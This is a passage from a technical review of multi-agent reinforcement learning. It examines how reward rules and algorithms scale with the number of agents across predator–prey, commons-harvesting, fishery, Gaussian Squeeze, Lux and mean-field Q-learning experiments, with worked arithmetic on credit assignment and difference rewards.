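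This experiment shows that a fixed policy failed in a world it hadn't trained for, but not that cycles require learning. The Lotka–Volterra equations contain no learning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, yet they produce cycles from fixed rates of birth, death and predation. Any reasonably competent hunters might therefore produce them too. One could test this by freezing the trained policy and keeping its original birth rate of 0.006, or by using hunters that follow hand-written rules. If the cycles still appeared, they would be due mostly to the rules for birth and death.

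A further run added a second type of prey, which a predator could catch alone. All three populations still cycled. The cycles are therefore less likely to depend on one particular set of rules, but the run did not test whether learning causes them.

### Group hunting among 10,000 and two million predators

The second set of experiments is closer to a test of reward scalability. Yang and colleagues made the predators immortal, so N stayed fixed, and supplied two kinds of prey. Only a group could catch a sheep, but a lone predator could catch a rabbit. Whenever the number of prey fell below a set level, they added more, alternating between sheep and rabbits. They measured the share of predators that took part in group hunting.

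That proportion dropped to nearly zero right after Yang and colleagues added rabbits. It rose slightly as the predators ate the rabbits, spiked soon after sheep arrived, and then levelled off. Every member of a group that catches a sheep gets a share, so hunting together isn't altruism, although the researchers describe the drop as a shift from altruistic to selfish behaviour. Predators had a reason to join whenever their share of a sheep was worth more than the rabbits they could catch alone in the same time.

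The experiment used 10,000 predators on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and two million on a grid of 10,000 by 10,000, and the same pattern appeared in both. This is evidence of learning at very large N, and it includes a description of what the agents did, which the claim about how many agents MAgent can host does not. Few studies in this field train agents under one sharing rule at two such different sizes.

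The comparison is an imperfect test of scale because the population grew 200-fold but the map only 100-fold, which doubled density from 0.01 to 0.02 predators per cell. Higher density gives each animal more groups to join and more rivals, and both could encourage grouping. The researchers don't report how many prey they supplied in either run, so food per predator may also have changed. If the pattern had broken down, it would have been unclear whether population size, density or food was responsible.

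It held, so at least none of these changes disrupted it. But predators compete only for nearby prey, so success in the larger run is weak evidence about the effect of N itself, as it would be on the enlarged Battle board.

The share of predators in groups is also a questionable outcome to compare. A designer would presumably care about how much each predator eats, which the paper doesn't report for either population. Under the sharing rule, predators could join groups just as often in both runs while eating much less in the more crowded one, because larger groups divide each sheep into smaller portions.

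Predators had a hand-built action for joining a group, and the rules defined what a group was and what it received. The predators learned when to use this action, which is simpler than learning to hunt together through movement alone, as predators in MAgent's pursuit game must. The timing of their grouping is also hard to interpret, because learning continued throughout. Predators may have learned a lasting policy, such as leaving the group when rabbits are in view, or the network may have been retrained towards or away from grouping after each delivery of prey. With two million predators, it received 200 times as many samples per step, so this retraining could have been quick. Running a frozen policy through several deliveries would distinguish these possibilities.

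### Fighting over food in Gather

Predators in Yang and colleagues' world compete for food but can't attack each other, while agents in MAgent's gathering game can do both. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gather* page, 495 agents share a map of 200 by 200 cells, and each needs five attacks to eat one item of food. Each attack on food earns a net 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and eating the item earns another 5, so a whole item is worth 7. Agents also lose 0.01 per step and 1 for dying.

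A single attack kills another agent. The attack carries a penalty of 0.1, and the documentation lists no reward for the kill. Leaving discounting aside, killing a rival is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting one more item by over 0.1 / 7 ≈ 1.4 percentage points. When an agent is about to share a food item with a neighbour, killing that neighbour will easily raise the chance by more than that.

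Killing distant competitors is different, because the benefit is spread across all the survivors. Suppose there are two food items per agent and the survivors end up with equal shares. With 5 agents, killing one raises each survivor's share from 2 items to 2.5, which gives the killer an extra reward of 3.5. With 495 agents, it raises each share by only about 0.004 items, a reward of less than 0.03, and the attack itself loses more reward than that. Killing distant competitors is therefore like contributing to a public good, and agents have less reason to do it in a larger population, though they still have an incentive to kill a neighbour over a particular item.

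Agents may also attack in self-defence. An agent that dies loses 1 point of reward and all the food it would have eaten later. If striking first would prevent a neighbour's attack, it raises the agent's expected reward whenever that attack is more than 10% likely, even without counting the lost food. Two agents that each expect the other to attack therefore both have reason to strike first, however much food there is.

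In the 2017 demonstration, Zheng and colleagues saw trained agents rush for the food at first, then try to kill each other when two came close. The Farama Foundation, by contrast, tells users on its page to expect agents to leave each other alone until food is scarce. The demonstration doesn't obviously support this prediction, though Zheng and colleagues didn't report how many attacks took place or how much food was left at the time. Counting attacks per meeting at different food levels would show whether the prediction holds. Repeating the count at several densities would show how much of the violence is due to agents meeting more often.

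### Harvesting food that grows back

The documentation for Gather doesn't mention food growing back, so an agent has little to gain by leaving any for later. In a commons dilemma, how much grows back depends on how much the agents leave. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes this dilemma, in which self-interested individuals use up a shared resource, from a public goods dilemma, in which individuals give something up to provide a resource that everyone can use. The arithmetic is similar, however, because a harvester keeps everything it takes but bears only about 1/N of the damage to future harvests.

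Researchers began studying such conflicts with deep reinforcement learning in 2017. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a gridworld in which agents earn reward by collecting apples. The chance that an apple grows back at each step depends on how many other apples remain within two cells of its location. It is 10% with more than four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch that agents strip bare stays empty until the episode ends.

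A lone agent on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples. The researchers then trained 12 independent DQN agents on a larger map. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and collected plenty of apples. Then they became skilled enough to strip the map about halfway through each episode. Although each agent was getting better at gathering apples throughout, at the low point they collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random.

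Comparing 1 agent with 12 doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents, because the map changed too. Perolat and colleagues designed the large map so that one agent couldn't remove all the apples but several could do so fairly easily. Depletion doesn't always result from having many agents. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024), a single forager that considered only its immediate reward used up its food and died.

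The 12 agents recovered by using a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either agent. After about 1,500 episodes, agents began to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later did so when apples were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples lasted, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. The way beam use spread beyond times of scarcity may also help explain the fighting in MAgent's gathering game, where attacks might start over scarce food and then become a habit.

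The reward rule therefore produced a good harvest by leading the 12 agents to reduce their own number. A designer would call this a success only if they cared about the apples and not about whether the agents left each other alone.

In another experiment, only one agent could use the beam. It drove the others out of a small territory, kept the apples there healthy, and earned more than they did. Inside a private territory, the harvester bears the full loss from overharvesting, much as dividing a public good locally gives the contributor a larger share of the benefit. But rewards became more unequal when Perolat and colleagues gave every agent the beam and added walls that made territories easier to defend.

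They also plotted a Schelling diagram, which shows how an agent's reward depends on the number of others following each of two policies. Leibo and colleagues had estimated incentives in an earlier study of social dilemmas, but their method didn't extend directly to more than two players. Late in training, an agent earned more with the beam than without it, however many others used it. But average reward was highest when 7 of the 12 agents did not use it. Schelling diagrams could be useful for studying reward scalability, because comparing them at several values of N would show at what size an incentive reverses.

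### Fisheries with more and more agents

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) came closer to a proper test by training groups of 2 to 64 agents to fish from a common stock. Each agent had its own network and observed only its own previous fishing effort and reward. They made the natural stock proportional to the number of agents, so fish per agent stayed the same, and trained new agents for every group size. They then varied how scarce the fish were.

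In this model, the fish survive even if everyone fishes at full effort, provided the natural stock exceeds about 0.79 units per agent. Below that limit, the agents have to restrain themselves. Small groups managed this even at fairly low stocks. For example, when the stock per agent was half the limit, four agents each fished at about 40% effort. With 32 or 64 agents, the fish ran out whenever restraint was needed.

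Danassis and colleagues then gave every agent an extra input, a number that changed in a repeating sequence like the days of the week. The agents could use it to take turns. In one group of four, two agents fished on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. With this signal, groups of 32 and 64 learned to preserve stocks below the limit, but larger groups still needed more fish per agent. Groups of 8 and 16 failed only when the stock was 30% of the limit or less, while groups of 32 failed at 50% or less and groups of 64 at 80% or less.

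The signal didn't change anyone's reward, so incentives alone probably don't explain why the larger groups failed without it. The results also qualify a claim in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) that groups of reinforcement learners will deplete a common resource unless they have an extra mechanism against exploiters, such as punishment or reputation. Danassis and colleagues' small groups avoided depletion without either.

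In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) trained up to 200 agents on a simpler fishery. The lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent. Each month, every agent requests between 0 and 50 tons, and whatever is left then doubles, up to the lake's capacity. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each per month indefinitely, or 120 tons each over a 12-month test.

In a simplified calculation, an agent that takes one extra ton leaves two fewer tons the next month. If all N agents then cut back equally to restore the stock, that agent gives up 2/N tons, or 1.8/N after applying the study's discount factor of 0.9. A lone agent would lose 1.8 tons to gain 1, so it would hold back. With two agents, the one that overfishes loses only 0.9, which is less than it gains, and the incentive to overfish grows as more agents are added. At a discount factor below 0.5, even a lone agent would overfish.

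If every agent instead receives the group's average catch as a team reward, the extra ton raises each agent's reward by 1/N now and lowers it by 1.8/N later. Holding back is then better at every N, but the difference is only 0.8/N. With 200 agents, that is 0.004 tons, which variation in the other agents' catches can easily hide.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained agents with both rewards, with a separate Q-table for each agent and a million steps at every size. The exploration rate is the share of actions that agents choose at random during training. The table gives the number of months the agents fished, including any month in which the lake collapsed, and the catch per agent:

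| Reward and exploration rate | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, 10% to 50% | 1 month, 20 tons | 1 month, 20 tons | 1 month, 20 tons | 1 month, 20 tons |
| Team, 10% | 12 months, 113 tons | 12 months, 107 tons | 3.2 months, 32 tons | 1 month, 20 tons |
| Team, 30% | 12 months, 62 tons | 12 months, 30 tons | 10 months, 40 tons | 3.2 months, 24 tons |
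| Team, 50% | 12 months, 2 tons | 12 months, 0 tons | 12 months, 12 tons | 5.4 months, 48 tons |

Individual reward failed at every size tested, so the problem was the reward rule itself more than its ability to scale. Team reward worked well for 5 and 10 agents at the lowest exploration rate but failed at 100 agents.

At a 50% exploration rate, small groups preserved the lake by catching almost nothing. The average random request is 21.25 tons, so random actions alone took about 10.6 tons per agent per month during training, more than the lake could sustain. The agents' best deliberate choice was to fish as little as possible, and they kept doing so after the random actions stopped. This would count as a success if measured only by how long the lake lasted. Even with the best of the three exploration rates at each group size, the catch per agent was 113, 107, 40 and 48 tons, so the larger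 groups did considerably worse.

The researchers' own algorithm, Kant-Q, keeps individual rewards but changes what the agents learn from them. An agent updates its estimates only when every agent has chosen the same action, so it learns how good each action is if everyone takes it. If the agents explored independently, their choices would almost never match. Even with 5 agents, each exploring half the time, all of them would randomly pick a given one of the eight catch sizes about once in a million tries. The agents therefore share a random seed during training, so they all explore the same action at the same time. Agents trained this way caught 120 tons each at all four group sizes.

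The same individual rewards led to collapse under one algorithm and to the best sustainable catch under another. But Kant-Q doesn't remove the incentive to overfish or protect against an agent that acts on it. During training, an agent that always took the maximum would prevent the others from learning about any smaller catch, since the agents would never all choose it. After training, the damage from one such agent depends on N. If it takes 50 tons while the others take 10 each, 10 tons remain in a lake shared by 5 agents, instead of the usual 50. In a lake shared by 200, 1,960 tons remain instead of 2,000.

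## Why a reward becomes harder to learn from as agents are added

In the fishery with a team reward, holding back was the better choice at every group size, yet groups of 200 failed to learn it. When many agents receive the same reward, each has to work out how much its own action contributed. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as the team grows, even if the incentives stay right.

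### How the noise grows

Suppose N agents each choose between working and resting. Every worker adds 1 to the team's total, working carries no penalty, and every agent receives the total as its reward. An agent that works instead of resting raises its own reward by 1, whatever the team's size. But its reward also includes the output of the other N − 1 agents. If each of them works half the time at random, the standard deviation of their combined output is 0.5√(N − 1), which is 1.5 with 10 agents, about 16 with 1,000 and about 500 with a million.

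To find out whether working increases its reward, an agent compares its average reward after working with its average after resting. Over T steps, the standard error of that comparison is √((N − 1)/T). For the true difference of 1 to be twice the standard error, the agent needs T = 4(N − 1) steps. That is 36 steps in a team of 10, about 4,000 in a team of 1,000 and about four million in a team of a million. The noise grows only with the square root of N, but halving the standard error takes four times as many steps, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to N.

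Paying each agent the team's average instead of its total doesn't help, because that divides the signal and the noise by the same number. Exploring less doesn't help either. If everyone works 97.5% of the time, the output of the 999 other agents has a standard deviation of about 5 instead of 16, but each agent rests only one step in forty, so it takes just as long to learn what resting does.

The calculation assumes that the agents act independently. If many agents change their behaviour at once, the noise can grow in proportion to N, and the experience needed then grows with N².

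Parameter sharing reduces the number of steps needed to learn. A shared network gets N samples from every step, and the total reward is higher on steps when more agents than usual happen to work. In this example, that completely cancels the growth caused by adding agents, so about ten steps are enough for a team of any size. Sharing saves this many steps only because all the agents are in the same situation. If 1,000 agents are spread over a hundred kinds of situation, the network has to separate a hundred effects from a single total, and it needs correspondingly more steps. Two agents in a gridworld rarely have the same view, so the saving there is probably much smaller.

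MAgent's individual rewards mostly avoid the problem, because whether a soldier's attack lands depends on one neighbouring cell. Thousands of soldiers elsewhere on the board add no noise to the reward for a hit, but the soldier also gets no credit for helping its teammates.

### Rewards for other agents' work

Noise hides the difference between two actions, and a team's improvement can make the worse action look better. Suppose an agent in a team of 100 tried working early in training, when the team's total reward was about 50, and then rested while the other 99 learned to work. Its estimate for resting has risen with the team's total to 99, but its estimate for working is still about 50 because it hasn't worked since. It therefore keeps resting, although working would bring the total to 100. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise, it would have to work 38 times before its estimate for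 working exceeded its estimate for resting.

This agent would earn more by contributing, unlike a free rider in a public goods game, but it hasn't learned that. Multiplying the reward wouldn't help, since both estimates would grow by the same factor.

### Subtracting what the others would have achieved

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed paying each agent for the difference it makes. If G is the team's result, agent i receives

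Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except agent i's)

They named this the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived. It is now more commonly called the difference reward.

The difference reward keeps the team's goal because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i does. If agent i switches actions while the others stay the same, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. The difference reward also removes noise because most of the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. In the example above, a worker receives exactly 1 and a resting agent exactly 0, so trying each action once is enough at any N. When the agents' contributions interact, some noise remains because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others are doing.

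Instead of removing the agent, a designer can subtract any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, and the reward will still agree with the team's goal, according to *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. One such quantity is the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, subtracting this average gives a clearer signal than removing the agent, but the average is harder to evaluate.

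The guarantee covers only changes by one agent at a time. Suppose a wall needs two builders and nobody is building. A single agent that starts gets a difference reward of zero, so it has no reason to continue, and the team can get stuck at a poor result that no single agent can improve. If three agents are building, each also gets zero, because the other two would be enough.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·exp(−x/6), which peaks at about 2.2 with six visitors and falls to practically nothing in a large crowd. The best arrangement puts six visitors on each of six nights and lets the other 132 ruin the seventh. The researchers compared three rewards, and in a typical run the agents had reached these results by week 2,000:

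| Reward for each agent | Total value of the week |
|---|---|
| Equal share of its own night's value | 3.25 |
| Total value of the week (team reward) | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

Equal shares failed because they rewarded agents for leaving the crowd. An agent in the crowd of 132 gets almost nothing, but it would get about 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors. When every agent follows this incentive, the crowd spreads out and overcrowds every night. The same move lowers the week's total by about 0.03, so an agent does better to stay in the crowd under both the team reward and the difference reward. These two rewards differ only in how easily an agent can detect that incentive.

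The team reward and the difference reward both eventually led to the best result, but the team reward took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a variant where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in that variant. After 2,000 weeks, the team reward worked well in small populations and worse in larger ones, while population size had little effect on the difference reward, as the noise argument predicts. But they don't say whether the ideal number of visitors rose with the population. If it stayed at six, the larger groups also had to clear more agents from that night.

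### The cost of computing a difference reward

In the bar problem, the difference reward is easier to compute than the team reward because an agent needs to know only how many visitors came on its own night, not on all seven.

Measuring an agent's contribution takes much more computation when its actions have lasting consequences. To learn exactly what an army in Battle would have achieved without a given soldier, one would have to replay the game without that soldier. Doing this for every soldier on the default board would take 162 replays. A board with 16,200 soldiers would need 16,200 replays, each with a hundred times as many soldiers, or about 10,000 times the computation.

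Wolpert and colleagues avoid replays by altering the record of what happened. They set everything the agent affected to a fixed value such as zero and evaluate G on the altered record, even if those events could never have occurred. This requires a formula for G and a good estimate of what the agent affected. The estimate is easy for a predator that tags one animal, but a soldier that holds a gap in the line could affect much of the battle.

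### Gaussian Squeeze

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* contains one of the clearest demonstrations of algorithms failing as agents are added. It uses a task called Gaussian Squeeze, which it credits to a 2014 workshop paper by HolmesParker and colleagues. Each of N agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's result depends only on the sum x of those numbers:

G(x) = x·exp(−(x − μ)²/σ²)

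The agents are like traffic controllers who each send up to nine vehicles onto a main road. They waste the road if they send too few and jam it if they send too many. The experiment set μ = 400 and σ = 200 and compared six algorithms with 100, 500 and 1,000 agents.

Four of the algorithms were baselines: independent Q-learning, two variants of it that favour actions that have often been followed by good rewards, and a method with a central critic. The other two were mean-field methods, which give each agent the average action of the others as an extra input. All six did very well with 100 agents. With 500 and 1,000 agents, both mean-field methods learned a good allocation within a few iterations, while the baselines failed to learn at all.

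The paper attributes this to noise from the other agents' exploration. It also suggests that the two variants failed because an agent sees different rewards for the same action and can't tell what it contributed, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

Some arithmetic points to another cause. Setting the derivative of G to zero gives x = 200 + √60,000 ≈ 445, where the result is about 423. Agents that choose at random pick 4.5 on average, so they start at very different distances from that optimum:

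| | 100 agents | 500 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action needed for the best result | 4.45 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Expected sum under random play | 450 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| Team result at that sum | 423 | about 10⁻³⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |

In the smallest case, random play earns about 98% of the maximum, even allowing for random variation in the sum. In the larger cases, the reward starts at practically zero, and no single agent can change it noticeably. The reward reaches even 1 only when the sum falls to about 920, which is more than 20 standard deviations below the average for 500 random agents. A difference reward wouldn't help at this stage, because removing any one agent would still leave the reward at practically zero.

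According to the paper's appendix, agents are scored with exploration switched off, always taking their highest-valued action, so an untrained team wouldn't necessarily score the same as random play. Agents in the Q-learning methods also share one network, which tells them apart only by an embedding, so before training they may well all pick the same number. A hundred agents score 400 if they all pick 4, but less than 2 if they all pick 9. The baselines may therefore have had to learn something at N = 100, even though good rewards were easy to come across.

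The largest case, with 1,000 agents, also tests whether agents that share a network can learn to behave differently from one another. If 500 agents all pick 1, they score 389, or 92% of the maximum. If 1,000 agents all pick 1, they score about 0.12, and if they all pick 0, they score nothing. They could do well if roughly 45% of them picked 1 and the rest picked 0.

Mean-field Q-learning used almost the same network and settings as independent Q-learning, so the extra input probably explains the difference in their results. But the target stayed at 400 while the population grew tenfold, so the experiment can't show whether the baselines failed because of noise or because of the fixed target. It is also unclear how the mean-field methods first found a usable reward.

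Rescaling the target with N would separate these causes. With μ = σ = 2N, random play would earn roughly 40% of the maximum reward at any N, and the best average action would always be about 2.7. If an algorithm then did worse with 1,000 agents than with 100, noise would be a much more likely reason. Setting μ = 4N and σ = 2N would be less useful because the task would be easy at every size, with almost nothing to learn.

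### One network for a thousand units

Another way to deal with credit assignment is to have a single learner control every agent. *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao et al., 2023) does this in Lux, a strategy game on a square grid 12 to 32 cells wide. Each of two teams starts with one worker and one city tile. Workers gather wood, coal and uranium and build more city tiles, which produce more workers. Workers and city tiles both burn fuel at night and disappear if they run out. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. The researchers saw up to 2,000 units on the board at once.

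One network receives the whole map as an image and outputs an action for every cell, and each unit carries out the action for the cell it occupies. This design, which Chen and colleagues say avoids the credit assignment problem, removes the need to divide a reward among separate learners, but the network must still learn which of many thousands of unit actions won the game.

Their own results show how hard that is. They trained the network in three phases. It first received frequent rewards for gaining workers, city tiles, research points and fuel. Next it received a single reward at the end of each game, equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. In the last phase it received only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They then left out some of the phases and measured the win rate on the smallest maps against the program that had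 won a public Lux competition:

| Rewards used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | about 0% |
| Frequent rewards only | about 50% |
| Frequent rewards, then win or loss | about 70% |
| Frequent rewards, then city-tile difference | 85% |
| All three in order | over 90% |

The reward that exactly matched the designers' goal was therefore useful only at the end of training. Training was harder still on larger maps, which hold more units. On 32-by-32 maps, training from scratch had reached only a 20% win rate after 1.6 million games, so the researchers trained on small maps first and continued on large ones.

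The central network also won 98 of 100 games against a version in which each worker decided for itself. That result is weak evidence about credit assignment, because the separate workers also had a different network and a hand-made mixture of individual and team rewards, and fixed rules controlled their city tiles.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting strategies emergent collective intelligence because they arise from individual decisions without an explicit coordination mechanism. Workers formed diagonal lines that advanced and retreated together and closed gaps when one of them died. The workers also left trees standing to regrow, at times collecting over five times the wood the map started with, then cut them down just before the end of the game to build more city tiles. The number of diagonal lines and the amount of wood collected generally rose during training, which is better evidence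 than a few striking recordings.

Neither the rules nor the rewards specify diagonal lines or forest protection, so these patterns are emergent in the same sense as the encirclements in MAgent. It is harder to defend describing them as the result of individual decisions. The network has 16 main layers, each extending its view by two cells in every direction, so one worker's action can depend on every cell of a 32-by-32 map. Similarly, pawns in chess form diagonal chains that the rules don't specify, but one player moves them all. Lux shows that one learner can discover group tactics for about a thousand units a side, but not that a thousand learners, each with a local view and its own reward, would find them.

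### Tasks that grow with the team

Two recent studies, unlike the Gaussian Squeeze experiments, adjusted the task as they added agents. In *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) had N agents travel to N targets on a grid. They raised N from 2 to 128 and enlarged the grid from 20 by 20 cells at N = 8 to 80 by 80 at N = 128, which kept the density at about 0.02 agents per cell. They also increased the time limit with the width of the grid.

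Their method, SALT, uses a matching algorithm to assign each agent a target and trains a shared policy to move a single agent to its target. The researchers prove that the team's lowest possible expected cost is no higher than the cost of the best matching, where each pair's cost is the expected cost for that agent to reach that target alone. The two are equal if movement is deterministic. Otherwise, the team may do better by changing the assignment as the agents move.

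SALT and MAPPO, a widely used method with a central critic, each had a budget of about two billion agent steps at each size. MAPPO brought fewer than 70% of agents to a target at N = 8. SALT brought 99% to a target at N = 128, although the budget allowed only about 98,000 games at that size, compared with 6.25 million at N = 8. Where both methods reached the same success rate, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer steps.

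This fits the noise argument, because a SALT agent's reward depends only on its own trip. But the number of agents can't explain the whole gap. SALT also had an easier job, since its policy takes six numbers as input at every N, while each MAPPO agent takes 5 + 3N, or 29 at N = 8, and has to learn which target to choose. SALT was also well ahead in a separate experiment with only seven agents, where its agents finished within 0.14 cells of the targets on average, compared with about one cell for MAPPO and about three for mean-field Q-learning.

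The method also depends on agents that don't affect one another. Pezzetti and colleagues allow weak interactions in their theory but exclude collisions and strong interactions. That rules out games like MAgent's pursuit, where the value of one predator's position depends on where the others are.

Persson, Lidman and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms*, designed a family of games for scaling studies. In continuous two-dimensional space, up to nine drones carry a message from one base to another, passing it on when they come within range. All the drones receive the same reward, a bonus for delivery minus a penalty for the whole team's movement. The distance between the bases and the delivery bonus both grow with the number of drones. If the bonus were fixed, the movement penalty could eventually exceed it, and the best policy would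 be for every drone to stay still.

A test from 10,000 starting positions compared two learning algorithms with a hand-written controller. MAPPO matched the controller's reward with one, three and five drones, but fell slightly behind with seven and clearly behind with nine. MADDPG, an older method with a central critic, kept pace with the controller when there were one or three drones, but had trouble with five and did very badly with seven and nine. Both algorithms had help in training, including temporary rewards for passing the message and starting positions close to the direct route.

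Because the reward grows with team size, these failures are less likely to come from a reward too small to be worth earning. The exact team size at which MAPPO begins to fail is uncertain, though. With nine drones, it delivered faster than the controller only in the version with directional antennas and a jammer, which should be the hardest. Persson and colleagues take this as a sign that results vary between training runs. The longer route also puts more time between a drone's early moves and the delivery.

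The shared movement penalties are an example of the noise problem. When nine drones move at full speed, each drone's reward includes eight times as much penalty from the others' movements as from its own. A difference reward would cancel the others' penalties if they would have moved the same way without that drone. Penalizing each drone only for its own movement would have a similar effect. The researchers mention this option but did not try it.

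## Learning against the average of one's neighbours

Mean-field reinforcement learning gives each agent an extra input, the average action of its neighbours, instead of changing the reward as a difference reward does. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field calculation replaces a particle's many neighbours with their average effect. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced the method in 2018. In Gaussian Squeeze, the method still learned with 1,000 agents, when the other algorithms had failed.

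### From every action to one average

Ideally, an agent j would learn a joint Q-function, Q(s, a₁, a₂, …, a_N), which gives its expected discounted reward in state s for every combination of the agents' actions. In Battle, each additional agent multiplies the number of combinations by 21.

To simplify this, the method considers one neighbour at a time. If agent j has n neighbours, it assumes that

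Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) = (1/n) Σ Q(s, a_j, a_k)

where the sum runs over the neighbours k. Each term values agent j's action in combination with one neighbour's action. This excludes effects that depend on several neighbours at once. In Tiger Deer, for example, a second tiger's attack earns agent j a reward but a third tiger's attack adds nothing, and no average of pairwise values can reproduce that.

The method then replaces the neighbours' individual actions with their average. Each action is a list with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest. Suppose a soldier has four neighbours and the only actions are attacking (1, 0) and moving (0, 1). If three neighbours attack and one moves, the mean action ā is (0.75, 0.25), which is the share of neighbours choosing each action. Each attacker deviates from the mean by (0.25, −0.25), and the mover deviates by (−0.75, 0.75).

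Taylor's theorem expresses each pairwise value in terms of the value at the mean:

Q(s, a_j, a_k) = Q(s, a_j, ā) + (slope at ā) · (a_k − ā) + ½R_k

The slope is the same for every neighbour, so averaging the middle terms means multiplying the slope by the average deviation. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero (here 3 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0), so the middle terms vanish. Only the remainders R_k are left. If M is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, each remainder lies between −2M and 2M, so the error in the averaged Q-value is at most M. The paper adds that the remainders of similar neighbours tend to cancel out. Ignoring them gives

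Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Q(s, a_j, ā)

In Battle, ā has 21 entries regardless of the number of neighbours.

With discrete actions, the remainder isn't needed, because a pairwise value is a table with one entry for each action the neighbour might take. The average over the four neighbours above is exactly 0.75 times the entry for attacking plus 0.25 times the entry for moving. Averaging does lose track of which neighbour did what, so a teammate attacking the soldier's own target counts the same as one attacking something else. A neural network that receives ā can learn any function of it, including "at least one neighbour attacks", so the method is more flexible than its derivation suggests.

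The update closely resembles ordinary Q-learning:

Q(s, a, ā) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, ā) + α [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here v(s′) is the average Q-value in the next state, weighted by how likely the agent and its neighbours are to choose each action. The agent picks its action at random, with higher probability for actions with higher Q-values. It needs ā to calculate these probabilities, but ā depends on what its neighbours are choosing at the same moment, so the algorithm uses the mean action from the previous step.

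The extra input reduces non-stationarity. The hypothetical hunters described earlier learned not to attack because partners rarely joined them early in training. A hunter that receives ā can keep one estimate for attacks that others join and another for attacks they don't. If the others later attack more often, both estimates of the immediate reward are still correct, and so are the old steps in the replay buffer. If the whole team shares a reward for its total work, ā also shows how much of that total came from the others.

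### A nine-agent example

The paper illustrates the update on a 3 by 3 grid whose edges wrap around, so every agent has four neighbours. Each agent points up or down, and its reward is the number of neighbours pointing the same way as it does, minus two. An agent's Q-table needs only ten entries, for two actions and five possible values of ā, whereas the nine agents' actions have 512 combinations.

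There are no later states, so the update reduces to Q ← Q + α(r − Q). Suppose an agent points down, all its neighbours do too, and its estimate for this case is 0.82. The reward is 2, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) ≈ 0.94. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate comes within 0.01 of the correct value after 46 updates.

### The convergence theorem

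According to the paper's main theorem, the Q-values converge to their Nash equilibrium values if the game has finitely many states and several conditions hold. Rewards must be bounded, learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, and agents must keep trying every action in every state while gradually settling on the best one.

The strongest condition is that every stage game must have an equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point. A stage game is the paper's term for the one-shot game that the agents' current Q-values define in a given state, at any point in training. At a global optimum, no other combination of actions would give any agent more. At a saddle point, an agent can't gain by changing its own action and can't lose if the others change theirs.

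Battle probably satisfies neither alternative. The two armies can't both get their best result, which rules out a global optimum, and a soldier would often do worse if its teammates stopped fighting, which rules out a saddle point. The paper acknowledges that the condition is strong but says the algorithm seems to work without it in practice.

The proof also appears inconsistent about the temperature, the setting that determines how random the agents' choices are. The proof requires the neighbours' mean action to settle at a single value, and whether it does depends on the temperature. According to the main text, the temperature must be low enough, but the calculation in the appendix requires it to be high enough. Meanwhile, the condition on exploration has the temperature falling to zero. The theorem therefore supports the method less strongly than the experiments do.

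### Global order from a local reward

The Ising model, which physicists use to explain magnetism, is a larger version of the nine-agent example. The researchers placed 400 agents on a 20 by 20 grid and gave each a reward of

r_j = (λ/2) Σ a_j a_k

where an action is +1 for up and −1 for down, the sum runs over the nearest neighbours, and λ is positive. With λ = 1 and four neighbours, the rewards are the same as on the small grid. They depend only on an agent's own neighbours, but the researchers measured the order of the whole grid with

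ξ = |N↑ − N↓| / N

where N↑ and N↓ are the numbers of agents pointing up and down. This order parameter is 1 if all agents agree, and averages about 0.04 if 400 agents choose at random.

At a temperature of 0.9, the agents mostly lined up. Around 1.2 they formed patches, and at higher temperatures the grid became disordered. The researchers compared these results with a direct simulation that used the system's energy formula, which the agents had no access to. The order parameter followed nearly the same curve in both, with the transition near 1.2.

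This is good evidence that mean-field Q-learning found the right values, and a clear case of global order that isn't specified in any agent's reward. It is not a hard test of the approximation, because an agent's reward in this game depends on its neighbours only through their average. The experiment also used a single grid size, so it doesn't show whether the reward scales.

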